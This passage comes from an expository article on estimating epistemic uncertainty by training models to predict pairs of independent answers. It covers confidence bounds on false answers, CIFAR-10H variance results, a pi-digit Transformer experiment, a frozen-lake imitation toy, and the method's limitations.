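This solves the problem of the stranger's birthday. A calibrated model gives each date a probability of 1/365. If it saw a date from someone who knows the birthday, it would repeat that date with near certainty, so $C$ is about 1/365 and up to 364 out of 365 such answers may be false, which is also the actual share. If the request is instead to name any date at random, each date still has a probability of 1/365, but seeing someone else's choice does not change that probability, so $C$ is 1 and no answer is false.

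A system can use $C$ to decide when to abstain. If it answers only when $C$ is at least 0.95, at most 5% of its answers are false. The model can draft its answers with any common sampling method, as long as the method uses no information about the input beyond the model's own predictions.

The bound is exact when an answer's true chance is either zero or a single fixed value, as with birthdays. Otherwise it overstates how many answers could be false. For the mixed coins, $C$ is $0.5/0.82=0.61$, so the bound allows for 39% false answers, even though every coin can land heads.

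### Held-out pairs as a check

For yes-or-no outcomes, pairs are useful even if the model is miscalibrated or never trained on pairs at all. Take any forecast $f$ and two new outcomes for the same input. Since the outcomes are independent given the input,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y_1-f)(y_2-f)\mid x\big]=(p^*-f)^2.$$

We can observe everything on the left-hand side. Its average over held-out pairs estimates the mean squared distance between the model's predictions and the true chances, which is calibration error plus grouping loss.

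For a constant forecast of 0.5, the product is 0.25 when the two flips agree and −0.25 when they don't. Two flips of the same coin agree 82% of the time for the mixed coins, so the average product is 0.16. For fair coins they agree half the time, so the average is 0. Flipping a thousand coins twice each is enough to estimate either average to within about 0.01.

Johnson and colleagues use this identity to correct the stated variances. They divide each product by the model's stated variance, or by a small floor $\varepsilon$ if the variance is lower, and compute an upper confidence limit $\gamma$ for the average. If the model is second-order calibrated, the average is at most 1. The interval

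$$f\pm\sqrt{\gamma\,\max(V,\varepsilon)/\beta}$$

then contains the true chance for at least a fraction $1-\beta$ of inputs, with no assumption about the true chances or the model. Barber's theorem doesn't apply because each input now has two outcomes.

The correction takes a lot of data. In the test with one input, Johnson and colleagues used a million held-out pairs and a floor of 0.0004. Even with a perfect $\gamma$ of 1, the narrowest 95% interval would extend about 0.09 on either side of the forecast. When they lowered the floor to 0.000001, small miscalibrations in the pair predictor inflated $\gamma$ and made the intervals very wide. When they raised it to 0.25, every interval had the same width, because the variance of a probability cannot exceed 0.25.

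### Photographs that people label differently

Johnson and colleagues also tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, each labelled by at least 50 people. The task was to predict the share of people who would choose each label. They trained every model first on 50,000 other images with three labels each, then on half of CIFAR-10H, and tested it on the other half. The pair models learned from two randomly chosen labels per image, and the others used the same labels as separate examples.

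The experiment includes two harder versions of the task. One randomly splits each class into three subclasses, which adds noise but nothing to learn about the image. The other rearranges the pixels in the middle of every image in the same way. This change is reversible, so it destroys no information, but it makes the images much harder for the networks to interpret. A good estimate of epistemic uncertainty should therefore rise only in the version with rearranged pixels.

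Each cell shows the variance that a method reported, followed by its actual squared error in parentheses, both summed over classes:

| Method | Original images | Random subclasses | Rearranged pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, all uncertainty counted as epistemic | 0.142 (0.065) | 0.574 (0.034) | 0.354 (0.314) |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 (0.053) | 0.007 (0.027) | 0.028 (0.289) |
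| Evidential network | 0.053 (0.430) | 0.031 (0.417) | 0.068 (0.629) |
| Network with an approximate Gaussian process | 0.005 (0.052) | 0.030 (0.026) | 0.014 (0.285) |
| Pair network | 0.052 (0.068) | 0.029 (0.037) | 0.252 (0.303) |
| Pair network with Gaussian process features | 0.054 (0.052) | 0.032 (0.028) | 0.280 (0.286) |

The ensemble's error grew more than fivefold when the pixels were rearranged, but its reported variance only doubled, to about a tenth of the error. For both pair networks, the reported variance was close to the error in all three versions. The results for the original images are averages over eight training runs, but those for the harder versions come from one run each.

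Average variance and average error could match by chance, so Johnson and colleagues also compared the two within groups of predictions that had similar estimated variances. On the original images, the average gap between variance and error was 0.009 for the better pair network and 0.039 for the ensemble, the best of the other methods. Predicting pairs barely reduced accuracy, and the better pair network classified 94.9% of images correctly, the same as the ensemble.

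### Digits of pi and a frozen lake

For text, Johnson and colleagues trained a small Transformer from scratch to answer requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π". Each correct answer was a randomly chosen true statement about the digit, such as whether it is even or how it is spelled. Early digits appeared in training far more often than later ones, so the model learned some digits and not others.

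The model had learned that digit 236 is an 8. It gave the answer "That's eight" a probability of only 5.7% because it could have said many other true things. After seeing that answer once, it gave the same answer a probability of 5.5%, so its confidence, the ratio of the two probabilities, was about 1. The model had not learned digit 2506. Its confidence was 0.53 that this digit is even and 0.09 that its name is spelled S-E-V-E-N, close to the shares of digits that are even and that are sevens.

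They sampled 120 statements about each of the first 3,000 digits. The share of false statements at each level of confidence was usually slightly below the theoretical limit. For the same number of answers, filtering by this confidence left as few or fewer false statements than filtering by probability or by how many other samples had the same meaning.

However, some confidences were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated pair predictor, and a few were in the thousands. These extreme values mostly belonged to wrong or garbled statements that the model had produced by chance and then assigned an even lower probability the second time. Johnson and colleagues therefore reject answers whose confidence is far from 1 in either direction.

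In the last experiment, a model learned to imitate experts who cross a small grid with a frozen lake in the middle. One of the lake's nine squares is unsafe. The experts always know which one, but the model is given its location only half the time. The experts earn 20 points for going straight over the lake and 19 for walking around it, so they often go over it. A model that imitates them without knowing the unsafe square's location will sometimes walk onto it.

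Johnson and colleagues trained the model on pairs of expert paths, with the same unsafe square for both paths in a pair. If all nine squares are equally likely to be unsafe, a straight path over three of them is unsafe a third of the time, so the confidence for that path can be at most 2/3. When the required confidence was at least 0.95, the model kept only paths around the lake if the unsafe square was hidden, but still crossed if it was visible. It also rejected some safe paths. This was a demonstration on a toy problem, and Johnson and colleagues didn't report how often the method fails.

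### Where a second answer comes from

The method needs two independent answers to the same question, which often don't exist because events such as tomorrow's weather or a patient's illness happen only once. A forecaster could pair two days with the same barometer reading, but the variance would then show only what the model had missed about the weather at that reading, not about the particular day.

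What counts as ignorance depends on how the pairs are chosen. If both flips come from the same coin, the mixed batch has a variance of 0.16. If someone draws a new coin from the batch for the second flip, the first flip doesn't help predict it and the variance is 0. Both answers are correct, because drawing a new coin changes the question from this coin's chance of heads to the batch's. Johnson and colleagues consider this a strength, since whoever collects the data can define the true chances by example. It also gives a practical meaning to Höltgen's point that a probability depends on which features of a situation are considered.

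Second answers are easier to get when people supply them. Many image datasets already have several annotators, and a developer could ask two experts to answer each prompt in a language model's fine-tuning data. Johnson and colleagues expect the method to work for large language models, but the largest model they trained on pairs had 85 million parameters. The method would also compare the model with the experts rather than the facts, so if all the experts share a misconception, a model that repeats it has a confidence of 1. If the experts differ in style in ways the model can't predict, its confidence falls even when its facts are right.

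The bounds on false answers also require calibrated predictions for pairs, which are harder to achieve than calibrated predictions for single answers. With ten classes, the model has to assign probabilities to 100 pairs, and with free text the number of pairs is practically unlimited. The first and second predictions must be calibrated jointly, not just separately, because the method depends on the relation between them. Training on log loss encourages calibration on pairs but can't ensure it if the model class is misspecified, as the logistic curve on two overlapping groups showed.

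Checking calibration is also difficult. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic (2025), in *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So*, propose a measure for whole lists of probabilities, which compares the predicted distributions with the distributions of actual outcomes given those predictions. They intend it for ranking models, and warn that it would be hard to turn into a test of whether a particular model is calibrated.

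Two answers also reveal only the average and variance of the true chances. Suppose that 32% of coins always land heads, 32% always land tails and the rest are fair. Two flips of the same coin then agree 82% of the time, exactly as in the mixed batch, so a pair predictor gives identical results for both batches. A third flip doesn't help, because both batches are symmetric around one half. After two heads, the chance of another is about 0.89 in either batch. A fourth flip does distinguish them, because after three heads the chance of another is 0.90 in the mixed batch and 0.94 in the new one. Johnson and colleagues conjecture that, without further assumptions, $k$ answers per input reveal only the averages of the first $k$ powers of the true chance.
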